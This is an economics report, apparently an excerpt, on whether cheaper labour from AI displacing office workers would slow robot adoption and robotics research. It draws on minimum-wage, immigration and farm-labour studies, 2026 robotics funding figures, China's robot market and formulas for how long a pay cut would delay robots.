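The 8% is relative to the average adoption rate, so the increase in percentage points is much smaller. If 1% of firms would otherwise adopt robots, a 10% higher minimum wage raises the share to 1.08%. Robots are rare even in Germany, where Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2020) found that only 1.55% of plants used them in 2018. An 8% increase from that level would be 0.12 percentage points, or about one extra plant in 800, though robot makers would still have 8% more customers.

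As with patents, adoption may respond more to pay itself than to the minimum wage. For example, if a 10% higher minimum wage raised a factory's average pay by only 2%, 8% more adoption would imply an elasticity of 4 with respect to pay. According to econlife (2026), the researchers also worry that their averages are too low, because adoption accelerated in the later years of the study.

Import records miss robots that firms buy from American distributors. Restricting the sample to single-plant firms also leaves out the big car makers, which are among the largest users of robots. Because governments rarely cut minimum wages, the study mostly shows what happens when labour becomes more expensive.

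Studies in other countries support the same conclusion. After Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, Deng and colleagues found that the manufacturing plants it affected were more likely to adopt robots. Turkey's 33.5% minimum wage increase in 2016 had no clear effect on robot imports across all manufacturers, but medium-sized and large firms did import more. Lichtenberg reports that Haichao Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) found that a higher minimum wage in China between 2008 and 2012 made firms more likely to adopt robots, especially productive and privately owned firms.

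In Turkey, larger firms responded most, whereas the extra American automation patents after minimum wage increases came mainly from small firms. A large factory can spread the cost of installing a robot over more output, but a small firm can patent an idea without installing anything.

### Factories in cities with many immigrants

*Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) examines a case closer to the crowding that the conjecture describes. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants live, so a wave of immigration to the United States in the 1980s and 1990s increased the supply of less skilled workers much more in some cities than in others. The paper uses this difference to study plants that made equipment and fabricated metal products.

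Plants in cities where less skilled labour grew faster adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. Plants elsewhere had started with similar plans, so the difference probably does not come from such cities attracting manufacturers with little interest in machines. The machinery replaced the least skilled workers but made moderately skilled workers more useful.

In an earlier working paper, *Immigration, skill mix, and the choice of technique*, Lewis compared government surveys of factory technology from 1988 and 1993. Where less skilled labour grew faster, plants adopted automation more slowly than they had expected to, and some gave up automation they already had. English farmers, by contrast, kept their threshing machines when labour became plentiful again after the wars with France. A modern factory can give up automation more easily if it leases its machines or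 has to replace them often.

Whether lower wages encourage or discourage investment depends on the kind of machinery. Lafortune, Tessada and Lewis (2019), in *People and Machines*, used immigration to study American manufacturing between 1860 and 1930. At first, machinery made both literate and illiterate workers more valuable, especially illiterate ones. It began to favour literate workers more around 1890. An inflow of less educated workers could therefore have encouraged investment in machinery in 1870 and discouraged it in 1990. Robots that do a worker's whole job resemble the later machinery, while AI that guides a manual worker through a repair might resemble the earlier kind.

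### Farms that lost their workers

San's study of the bracero programme showed that patents for harvesting machines increased after Mexican labourers left American farms at the end of 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied what farmers did in the meantime in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. They used government archives to reconstruct how many braceros worked in each state, and compared states by the Mexican share of seasonal farm labour in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas.

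Their model predicts that in a state where braceros had been 30% of the workforce, pay should have risen by about 12% if farmers could change neither their equipment nor their methods, and by about 3% if they could buy more of the same equipment. Pay in the states that lost the most workers actually rose no faster than in states that had employed few braceros, and more slowly than in states that had employed none. Statistical tests reject both predictions.

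Tomato harvesting machines had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each worker's output, but few growers used them. Growers in California adopted them rapidly as soon as the braceros left, while growers in Ohio, which the policy change did not affect, did not. Clemens and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence for machines that picked cotton and prepared sugar beet fields.

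No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, citrus fruit and several other crops, so farmers grew less of them. Of the six such crops whose production the study tracks, five had large and lasting declines. Farmers could respond to a shortage of workers only with machines that had already been invented.

If the same thing happened in reverse, warehouses that could already buy capable robots might buy fewer of them when displaced office workers arrived looking for work. Restaurants with no robot cook available could only hire more cooks and serve more meals. Crowding would then reduce robot makers' current sales to warehouses, but for restaurants it would affect only the sales that robot makers expect in the future.

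Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) describe a slower response to another loss of workers. The Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black labourers out of the flooded counties, and their numbers did not recover. Landowners there gradually modernised their farms and used more capital than landowners in similar nearby counties that had not flooded. This case is less clear than the tomato growers' because a flood also destroys buildings and equipment, which gives landowners another reason to modernise when they rebuild.

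### How machines can hold pay steady

The bracero study complicates the conjectured link between wages and robots. Farmers bought machines because workers were scarce, but pay hardly changed. Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which some farmers use the old method and others use the new one.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a region has 100 acres of tomatoes. An acre takes two workers to pick by hand or one with a machine, and the machine costs $15 for each hour of labour it saves. As long as growers use both methods, the wage must be $15 an hour, because every grower would want a machine at a higher wage and none would at a lower one.

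| Workers | Acres picked by hand | Acres picked by machine | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 12 | 88 | $15 |
| 160 | 60 | 40 | $15 |
| 190 | 90 | 10 | $15 |
| More than 200 | 100 | 0 | Below $15 |

When the number of workers falls from 160 to 112, growers more than double their use of machines. When it rises from 160 to 190, they use machines on 75% fewer acres. Pay stays the same in both cases and falls only when there are enough workers to pick every acre by hand.

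Crowding could therefore reduce robot sales before it reduced pay. In a warehouse district where people and robots do the same job, wages might stay the same while the robot maker lost most of its orders. Lewis similarly concludes that immigration lowers the relative pay of less skilled factory workers by less than it otherwise would, because plants can rent automation machinery at a fixed price.

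Growers would keep using many of the harvesters they had already paid for, so sales would stop first and the number in use would fall only as machines wore out. The example leaves this out because it assumes that growers can give up machines as easily as they acquire them.

Few employers are yet in this position with robots. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the American AI company Anthropic, estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, although mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. In the other tasks, employers have no robots to replace with workers when pay falls, so more workers crowding into those jobs could push pay down further. Robot makers would lose few current sales as a result, because employers don't buy robots for those tasks even at today's wages.

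### Ageing workforces

Workers can also become scarce slowly and predictably. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that an ageing population leaves employers short of the middle-aged people who do much of the manual work in factories. They compared countries between the early 1990s and 2014 and found that ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences in robot adoption. Countries that aged faster also produced more automation inventions.

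Countries that age quickly may differ in other ways that encourage robot use, such as having a large car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also compared industries, and found that ageing had a stronger effect on robot use in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers.

Ageing populations could offset some of AI's effect on demand for robots. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing and already buy many robots, so a robot maker that exports to them would keep much of its market if pay for physical work fell in the United States. But if AI displaced office workers in those countries too, some could take the jobs of retiring factory workers. Younger office workers would be more likely to do this than those close to retirement.

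### From robot sales to new inventions

When wages change, employers can adopt existing machines faster than inventors can develop new ones. California's tomato growers switched harvesting methods almost at once. Patenting for the affected crops also rose quickly, but it stayed high for at least 15 years, long after growers could have bought the machines already on sale.

An example shows how the effect on adoption fades. Suppose 1,000 warehouses could use a robot and, each year, 10% of those without one buy one. If lower wages reduce that rate to 8%, the robot spreads as follows.

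| Year | Sales at 10% | Sales at 8% | Share with robots at 10% | Share with robots at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 66 | 57 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 39 | 38 | 65% | 57% |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 88% | 81% |

From the twelfth year on, the maker sells more robots each year at the lower rate than at the higher one, because more warehouses still lack a robot. It eventually recovers most of the sales it lost earlier. But if wages fell below the robot's break-even wage, new sales would stop for as long as wages stayed below it.

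The timing of sales matters more for invention. In the first five years, the maker sells 17% fewer robots, so it has less revenue for research when it may need the money most. A young company might not survive until sales recover. Its robots also operate for 18% less time in that period, so engineers have less operating data and fewer faults to learn from.

Robot makers can learn from the machines they sell, as the makers of English threshing machines probably did. They can also send a software improvement to every robot they have sold, so what they learn in one warehouse can help their other customers.

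The present market is so small that investors may care less about current sales than expected ones. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, robots will take 40 years to compete on cost in 10% of job tasks. Investors in general-purpose robots today are probably betting that prices will fall faster.

### How far a legal minimum stops the fall

The share of a robot's savings that a minimum wage protects depends on the robot's cost. The table assumes that a worker initially earns $20 an hour and that pay then falls to the legal minimum.

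| Robot's hourly cost | Saving at $20 | Saving at a $15 minimum | Saving at a $7.25 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $0 | −$7.75 |
| $12 | $8 | $3 | −$4.75 |
| $10 | $10 | $5 | −$2.75 |
| $5 | $15 | $10 | $2.25 |

A $15 minimum wage guarantees a saving only from robots that cost less than $15 an hour. At today's costs, the federal minimum of $7.25 would guarantee a saving from very few robots. But 30 states and the District of Columbia had higher minimums in July 2025, according to the Cato Institute. The effect of crowding on robot sales could therefore differ a lot between states, even if AI displaced the same share of office workers in each.

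If prices rise by 3% a year, a minimum wage that legislators do not raise loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. Someone who funds a robot that will go on sale in ten years therefore has to guess how future governments will set the minimum wage. If crowding left many people in badly paid jobs, voters might demand higher minimum wages, and employers would then save more by using robots.

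Minimum wage laws also leave out some workers. *Do minimum wage laws affect those who are not covered?* finds that pay rose with the minimum wage for covered American workers, but not for farm workers with limited coverage. A minimum wage would do less to preserve the market for fruit-picking robots than for warehouse robots. Many self-employed drivers and couriers aren't covered either, and Anthropic lists driving among the jobs most exposed to current robots.

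Where a minimum wage does stop pay from falling, displaced workers still look for jobs, so employers can choose more productive people and no longer need signing bonuses. Automation research can then decline even if pay does not, as happened in the German regions that received ethnic German immigrants. A minimum wage may therefore only partly protect robot makers when workers are plentiful.

Jobs near the minimum wage may also matter less to robot makers than better-paid ones. LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026) is an interview about a paper by Acemoglu and Jonas Loebbing, who argue that mid-skill tasks may be the most profitable to automate. If newcomers crowd mainly into the worst-paid jobs, they would compete with machines that employers already had less reason to buy. Welding and machining robots would keep more of their market, unless the crowding spread to those jobs.

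Evidence on employment fits the idea that a higher minimum wage leads employers to automate, but it is less direct. Lordan and Neumark (2017), in *People Versus Machines*, found that minimum wage increases in the United States reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. They classified jobs by how easily machines could do them but did not observe whether employers installed any, so some employers may have cut staff or hired more skilled people instead.

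### Do labour costs drive the adoption of software?

The conjecture depends on software responding less to wages than robots do. The closest evidence concerns general information technology (IT) rather than AI. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* uses the same kind of comparison across state borders as the robot study, but measures how much American workplaces budget for IT. After a significant increase in a state's minimum wage, IT budgets rose by 0.512% of revenue, from an average of 2.289%. A workplace with $10 million in revenue would have raised its IT budget by 22.4%, from about $229,000 a year to about $280,000.

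This complicates the conjecture. Minimum wages mostly affect people such as cashiers, kitchen staff and warehouse workers, not accountants. If employers respond to higher pay in physical jobs by spending more on computers and software, they might respond to crowding by spending less. Demand for self-checkout and ordering kiosks could then fall along with demand for robots. The study cannot show which would fall more, because it measures spending, while the robot study measures how many firms adopt robots.

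Other software helps manual workers instead of replacing them. For example, a program that tells warehouse staff where to find each item lets an employer hire people with less experience. Like the warehouse exoskeleton, this kind of software could gain customers from crowding.

Most of the evidence on AI itself comes from asking firms what keeps them from adopting it. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a survey of American manufacturers that McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson (2026) conducted with the Census Bureau. In 2021, fewer than 23% of firms had adopted any AI-related technology. Firms reported that the main obstacles were cost, a lack of clear uses and a lack of staff with the right skills.

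These answers don't show how much wages matter. Managers who call AI too expensive may be comparing its price with the pay of the workers it could replace, in which case higher wages would change their answer. But managers who see no use for AI probably wouldn't buy it whatever they paid their workers. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the prices or abilities of current systems.

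Workplaces with higher output per worker in 2019 were less likely to report using AI by 2021. If productive workplaces also pay more, as they usually do, we would expect the opposite if high wages drove adoption. But the productive workplaces may have had less to gain from changing methods that already worked. In a separate study, the same four researchers found that AI lowers manufacturers' productivity at first and raises it only later. This early loss adds to the cost of adopting AI, so wages must be higher for AI to pay for itself than if the subscription were the only cost.

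Nobody seems to have studied whether firms with expensive office workers adopt more AI than similar firms with cheaper ones. The usual method of studying minimum wage changes would not work, because they rarely affect office salaries. AI has also become available almost everywhere at once, which makes it hard to find a comparison group. Researchers could instead follow companies with offices in several countries and check whether they introduce AI sooner where salaries or payroll taxes have risen. If they do not, that would be evidence that AI is already so cheap that office pay has little effect on adoption.

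## What drives spending on AI and robotics research today

Investors who expect AI to displace office workers have put more money into robotics in 2026 than in any earlier year. If falling wages make robots less worthwhile, these investors should already be cautious about investing in them. Their spending may be evidence against that conjecture, depending on what the money pays for and why they provide it.

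### How much investors are spending

Venture capital has become heavily concentrated in AI. Investors put more into start-ups of all kinds in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to Liao's *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (2026). They invested another $170.9 billion in the third quarter, much of it in a few very large AI deals, according to the accounting firm KPMG's figures in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). These totals leave out most spending on data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mainly from profits and borrowing.

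Robotics receives much less investment than AI, but its funding is growing fast. The venture capital firm F-Prime Capital counted $50.7 billion of robotics investment in the first nine months of 2026 and expects $60.7 billion for the full year, up from $22.1 billion in 2025 and $8.5 billion in 2023 (Faisal, 2026, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*). Most of the 2026 money went to a few companies.

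Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* cites a lower count from the data company Crunchbase, which recorded $9.9 billion of venture funding for robotics in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. F-Prime's figures average almost $17 billion a quarter. Either funding slowed over the summer or F-Prime counts more kinds of company. Crunchbase's figure is about 6% of the venture capital that KPMG recorded for the quarter.

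Some of the money now comes from stock markets. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, raised about $905 million in Shanghai in August, and its shares closed 460% higher on their first day of trading. A merger with a listed shell company valued Agility, which makes the Digit robot, at $2.5 billion, roughly 1,400 times its 2025 sales (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

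### Separating research from construction and purchases

Most of these sums cover more than research. A data centre trains new AI models and also runs existing ones for customers, often on the same chips, so even its owner may struggle to separate out the research cost. A robotics start-up spends its investors' money on engineers, but also on building robots, finding customers and covering early losses. Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, only part of which came from research.

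The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, valued industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion a year in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). That is what factories spend on finished machines. Investors committed about three times as much to robotics companies in nine months, mostly for machines that do not exist yet or hardly sell.

In a few cases, employers fund the research directly. Symbotic, an American maker of warehouse robots, has spent more than $1 billion developing its technology. Walmart has agreed to pay it $520 million as part of a programme to develop systems for online grocery orders, and to buy 400 of the systems if they perform well enough. The $520 million is not purely for research, because Walmart paid $230 million of it when it sold its own robotics business to Symbotic. But Walmart pays both for the invention and for the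 warehouse workers, so the link from wages to research should be unusually direct.

The largest technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Tesla, are harder to assess because they do not publish separate budgets for their robotics research.

### Can wages explain the boom?

Current wages cannot explain why robotics funding grew so fast. F-Prime's forecast implies a rise of about 175% in one year, while American construction pay rose about 4% over a similar period. In the highest estimate by Hémous and colleagues, patents increase by about 5% for each 1% rise in wages. Even if funding responded as strongly, a 4% pay rise would increase it by only about 20%. Investors must have changed their minds about something else, most likely what robots will soon be able to do.

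Most humanoid robots do not yet replace workers. *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations* cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that customers installed about 16,000 in 2025, mainly for data collection and research. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint's count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues responsible for most of the recent growth. Warehouse wages have little effect on whether a theme park buys a robot to entertain visitors.

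Wages could still determine the size of the eventual reward. William Blair, an American investment bank, estimates that employers in the United States pay $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion a year for the kinds of physical work that humanoids might do. If that wage bill were $1.5 trillion and robots did a tenth of the work at half the cost of the workers, employers would save $75 billion a year. If pay then fell 20% and the robots cost the same as before, the saving would fall to $45 billion. That would still justify a lot of research, but some projects would no longer be worth funding.

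### Robots that compete with a payroll

*AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) explains that the venture firm Alumni Ventures sizes the robot market by the wages employers pay for dull, dangerous or hard-to-fill work, not by what they spend on equipment. In Beer's view, robots can take over jobs such as moving warehouse containers if they cost $12 for an hour's worth of completed work, and most warehouse work if they cost $6. If pay fell, robots would have to become cheaper to take over the same jobs.

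Agility rents out robots as well as selling them, which changes how a fall in wages would affect it. It plans to charge $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $535,000 over five years. Agility assumes 31,000 hours of use in that time, so the robot would cost about $17 an hour. A customer would save $13 an hour compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour. If labour costs fell 20%, to $24, the saving would fall by almost half, to $7.

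If wages fall, a customer that rents a robot from Agility, unlike an employer that has bought one, can return it when the contract ends. Agility would probably cut the rent to keep its robots from sitting idle. It says each robot costs it $10 to $12 an hour to run, so it has some room to lower the price. The robots would then stay in customers' warehouses, but Agility would have less money for research.

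Beer argues that many robots do work that would otherwise go undone, rather than replace a worker. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute project that American manufacturers may need 3.8 million new workers by 2033 and fail to fill 1.9 million of those jobs. If an hour of factory work produces $60 after materials and the factory cannot find a worker, a robot that rents for $17 an hour adds $43. If the factory can hire someone for $30 an hour, the robot adds only $13 more than the worker would. Being able to hire therefore lowers the robot's value by about 70%, even if wages stay the same.

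The shortage of workers could therefore weaken as a reason to invest if AI displaces many office workers. About 1% of American workers could fill all 1.9 million jobs, although many of those jobs require skills that former office workers lack. The German evidence supports this, since automation patents fell when immigrants filled vacancies, even though wages hardly changed.

Several other common arguments for robots also depend on scarce labour. Bain & Company, a consultancy, lists ageing populations, difficulty in hiring for in-person jobs and opposition to immigration. It also expects tariffs and subsidies to bring factories back to rich countries, where labour is expensive. Al Makke, an engineering director at the German parts maker Schaeffler, which uses Digit at an American plant, told Fortune that companies moving production to the United States would face high labour costs and too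 few workers, which would lead them to automate more. Crowding would weaken this motive. Tariffs might still bring factories back, but they would need fewer robots.

### Motives that do not depend on wages

National rivalry is a common argument for funding robots. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, called humanoids "a critical driver of American technology leadership" in comments published by The Robot Report. In testimony to a Senate committee, Agility warned that a Chinese humanoid was on sale in the United States for less than $20,000, a tenth of the price of its own robot, Digit. Agility has an interest in this argument, and it stressed competition with China to senators but compares Digit with a $30 worker when presenting to investors. Still, a government that accepts the argument may fund robots even if they don't save employers any money.

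Money from armed forces also depends little on wages, because an army that wants a machine to scout a minefield does not compare its cost with a soldier's hourly pay. According to Beer, defence was the largest category of robotics investment in 2025, at $8 billion, in data from the research firm PitchBook. If F-Prime, which also uses PitchBook data, defines robotics in the same way, defence made up more than a third of its total for the year.

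AI companies have another motive, which is the prospect of AI that improves itself. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, describes the idea, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, that an AI more capable than any person could build a better AI, which could then build an even better one. A company that believes this has a reason to fund AI research no matter how little accountants earn, so spending on software, which already responds little to wages, responds even less. Sexton also notes that some researchers think AI needs physical skills before it can match people's general abilities. A company that agrees might fund robots for the same reason.

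### Wages when the robot goes on sale

Investors in robots need to forecast wages many years ahead. Agility plans to have about 800 of its new robots at work in 2027 and up to 25,000 by 2035. If customers rented them all, annual revenue would rise from about $82 million to $2.55 billion. Even an investor who wants a 15% yearly return would value the 2035 revenue today at about ten times the 2027 revenue. Wages in 2035 therefore matter much more to Agility's value than wages now.

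An investor who expects robots to succeed should also expect AI to have changed wages by then. The most ambitious robotics projects rely on AI models that can handle unfamiliar places and objects. If those models become good enough, similar ones will probably also do a lot of office work.

Suppose an investor considering a robot for physical work thinks slow and fast progress in AI are equally likely. With slow progress, pay for that work is $20 an hour, but the robot never works well enough to sell. With fast progress, the robot works and costs $10 an hour, but displaced office workers have pushed pay down to $16. An investor who used the average wage of $18 would expect the robot to save $8 an hour, a third more than the $6 it saves in the only case where it sells.

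Confidence in AI is a reason to revise a wage forecast, but the revision could be upwards. In most of Kording and Marinescu's simulations with growing AI, wages rise. If fast progress raised pay for physical work to $25, the robot would save $15.

It is unclear whether investors make such revisions. William Blair's wage bill and Agility's $30 figure for a worker both reflect current pay. Investors may have considered crowding and thought it unlikely, or they may never have considered it. Either would be consistent with the funding boom.

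### Do companies warn about falling wages?

Listed companies have to tell investors about their risks, so a maker of warehouse robots that feared cheap labour would have a reason to mention it. In the risk summary of its annual report for the year to September 2025, Symbotic warns that customers may adopt warehouse automation more slowly than it expects, but does not mention falling pay. Elsewhere it warns that some large customers could "retain manual solutions". Cheaper workers would make this more likely, but Symbotic does not give that reason. It does warn that competition for skilled staff could raise its own costs.

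In a draft prospectus for a share sale in Hong Kong, Geek+, a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, attributes growing interest in its robots partly to customers' wish to reduce labour costs. In the same passage, it warns that strict regulation, an economic downturn or delays by customers could slow adoption. It does not mention cheaper labour as a risk there, even though that would weaken customers' motive to buy robots.

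William Blair recommends humanoid robots to investors as a way to "hedge against labor cost inflation". Such a hedge should lose value when labour costs fall. The bank's advice therefore implies the risk that falling wages could redirect research investment, although the bank does not mention it.

The lack of a warning about cheap labour is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Companies tend to list dangers that have already hurt them or their competitors, and American warehouse pay has not yet fallen. They may also think a warning about slow adoption already covers cheap labour.

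Agility expected its merger with a shell company to raise more than $620 million, but it raised about $465 million because holders of 61.5% of the shell company's ordinary shares asked for their money back, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026). They received $10.29 a share in cash, while new investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn paid $10. This price difference is a simpler explanation for the withdrawals than wages, because anyone who doubted that the shares would rise had good reason to take the cash.

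### China: lower wages and more robots

China installed nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, although its factory workers earn much less. This is the most obvious problem for the theory that expensive labour drives automation. The figures in the table come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
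|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

Robot installations grew fastest in the two countries with the lowest wages and fell in Japan and Germany, where wages are high and the workforce is ageing. Yearly changes are weak evidence of the effect of wages because a few large industries can greatly change the total. China's car makers installed 38% more robots than in 2024, and its metal and machinery firms installed 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

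China also has far more factory workers, so robots per worker make a fairer comparison, but the published figures conflict. In 2026 the IFR put the United States at 307 robots per 10,000 factory workers and China at 166, according to The Robot Report. Another article in The Robot Report, also citing the IFR, puts China at almost twice the American level. The two counts probably use different estimates of how many factory workers China has. Atkinson, Ostertag and Long (2025), of a Washington think tank, also put China ahead and complain that the United States lags behind a country with much cheaper labour.

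A rough calculation shows how much the choice between the two figures matters. Suppose Chinese factory labour costs a quarter as much as American labour, and robot use responds to wages with an elasticity of 0.8, as adoption did in the American study of minimum wages. Based on wages alone, China would then have about a third as many robots per worker as the United States. The IFR's lower figure puts it at 54% as many, or 1.6 times the prediction, and the higher figure is about six times the prediction. Economists estimated this elasticity from small wage differences, and it may not hold for such a large one, but by either figure something other than wages is encouraging robot use in China.

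Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. The IFR represents robot makers, which benefit when other governments copy such strategies, but critics of China agree that the state has spent heavily. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, told the US Commerce Department that Beijing had "poured resources" into researching and making industrial and humanoid robots. Such support works partly by lowering a robot's break-even wage. If subsidies and large-scale production cut a robot's cost from $15 to $7 an hour, it becomes worth buying where workers earn $8.

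China's mix of industries and ageing population may also explain its robot purchases, alongside policy. China makes a large share of the world's electronics and cars, and those two industries bought almost half of its new robots. The IFR expects labour shortages caused by ageing to keep demand growing. A Chinese manufacturer may therefore buy robots because it expects labour to become scarce, even though labour is still cheap by American standards.

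The minimum wage study by Haichao Fan and colleagues showed that wages also matter within China. State support seems to have increased the number of robots employers use at any given wage, but wages still affect their decisions. Geek+, a Chinese robot maker, lists the loss of government subsidies as a possible result of tougher competition, so a change in policy is a more obvious danger to the company than a fall in wages.

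China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 steers AI research towards physical uses and puts robots at the centre of industrial policy, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Some people expect cheap labour to shift research the other way, from robots to software. If American investors lost interest in robots because warehouse pay fell, Chinese companies might continue the research and sell the results abroad.

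Private investors have become more cautious despite state support. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* reports that Chinese companies working on robots and other AI with a physical body raised 33.3 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 29% less than their quarterly average in the first half. An investor told the news service that many funds were waiting and did not want to take risks.

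### Do AI and robotics compete for resources?

Funding for AI software and robotics both grew sharply in 2026. If investors had a fixed amount to spend, the money for AI software would have had to come from something else, perhaps robotics. Robotics might have received even more if AI companies had raised less, but there is no sign that the AI boom has left it short of money.

Investors fund robotics partly because they increasingly treat robots as a use of AI. Sexton describes robots that run on vision-language models, which combine a language model like the one behind ChatGPT with software that interprets images. Developers also train robots in simulated factories, using software from the chip maker Nvidia. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that made its name in software, has raised $1.1 billion for the physical side of AI, including robots. According to HumanoidMegaHub, Amazon has built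 a robot-control model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and runs it on 500 robots. The cost of training that model could count as AI research or robotics research, so any estimate of how money is split between the two fields depends partly on how such costs are classified.

Robotics research may compete with other AI work for chips and people. The same processors can train a robot's model or a chatbot, and when they are scarce, the company that expects to earn more from them can pay more. Symbotic, where nearly half of about 2,000 employees work in engineering and related fields, says competition for skilled staff can be intense. If software companies raise salaries to attract the people who train robots' models, robotics research becomes more expensive, and the same funding pays for less of it.

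A few companies have already moved from robots to software. Sanctuary AI, which developed humanoids, gave up its hardware in June 2026 and now focuses on software. K-Scale Labs and Cartwheel Robotics had closed in the previous eight months. Beer contrasts companies that promised robots for every purpose with those that sell a robot for one task, and does not blame cheap labour for these failures. Sanctuary's engineers may still contribute to robotics, since other companies' robots need software.

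Many investors are backing humanoid robots because they expect AI models to keep improving. If they stopped expecting this, robotics could lose funding along with AI software, even if warehouse pay kept rising.

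## How long a wage fall would delay capable robots

Lower pay for physical work could delay robots in two ways. Robots that already work well would take longer to become cheaper than workers, and new kinds would take longer to invent. Simple formulas can express both delays in years, but the results are illustrations rather than forecasts because they depend on assumptions about future costs.

### Waiting for robots to become cheap enough

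Suppose the cost of a robot, for each hour of human work it replaces, falls by a share *d* every year. If pay falls from *w*₀ to *w*₁, the robot's cost has to fall further by the same proportion before employers will want it. The extra wait is:

**delay in years = ln(w₀ ÷ w₁) ÷ −ln(1 − d)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A 20% fall in pay adds about 1.4 years if robots become 15% cheaper each year, and about 0.4 years if they become 40% cheaper each year. The formula applies to robots that still cost more than the workers they would replace. If a robot already costs less than the lower wage, the pay cut doesn't delay it.

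The table applies the formula to several sets of prices.

| Prices | Fall per year | Delay from a 10% pay cut | Delay from a 20% pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 1995–2025 | 5% | 2.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Unitree's four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 11% | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Humanoids, forecast for 2024–2030 | 17% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| Unitree's humanoids, 2025 | 36% | 0.2 years | 0.5 years |

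The industrial prices come from Kording and Marinescu and are adjusted for inflation. The forecast is from the research firm IDTechEx, which expects the average humanoid to cost about $37,000 in 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Unitree's 2025 prices come from KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, which reports that the company's average humanoid sold for 35.7% less, at about $24,000.

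Unitree's average humanoid price has probably fallen faster than the prices of comparable robots. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, the company sold only five humanoids in 2023, all of them one full-size model priced at nearly 600,000 yuan, and introduced a smaller model the next year. Part of the later fall in the average price therefore came from selling smaller robots. American employers may not benefit from Chinese prices, because the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list, as Black (2026) reports in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*.

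Robot prices also leave out how much work a robot does. Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If better software closed that gap over three years while prices fell 17% a year, the cost of using robots to do an hour's worth of human work would fall about 34% a year. A 20% pay cut would then delay the point at which robots cost no more than workers by only about six months.

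Rising pay elsewhere in the economy would also shorten the delay. Agility's sales model for its Digit robot assumes that a worker's cost rises 5% a year, according to 虎嗅网. If pay grew at that rate after a one-off 20% fall, and robots became 17% cheaper each year, the fall would delay break-even by about 11 months instead of 14.

### How lower sales slow the fall in costs

The formula treats the yearly fall in robot costs as given, but costs fall partly because factories make more robots. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as it did for solar panels. One extra doubling would therefore make up for a 20% pay cut. If production grew 30% a year, it would double in 2.6 years.

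Production is now growing much faster. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). At that pace, shipments would double in less than six months. Much of this demand comes from outside warehouses, so warehouse robots could benefit from cheaper motors and batteries developed for other customers.

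A company that depends on warehouses has less protection. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that the parts for one Digit robot cost about $150,000. Agility expects to cut this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. But if each robot lasts five years, its plan to have 25,000 working in 2035 implies building an average of only about 5,000 a year over the preceding five years. Fewer orders would delay the fall to $30,000 even further.

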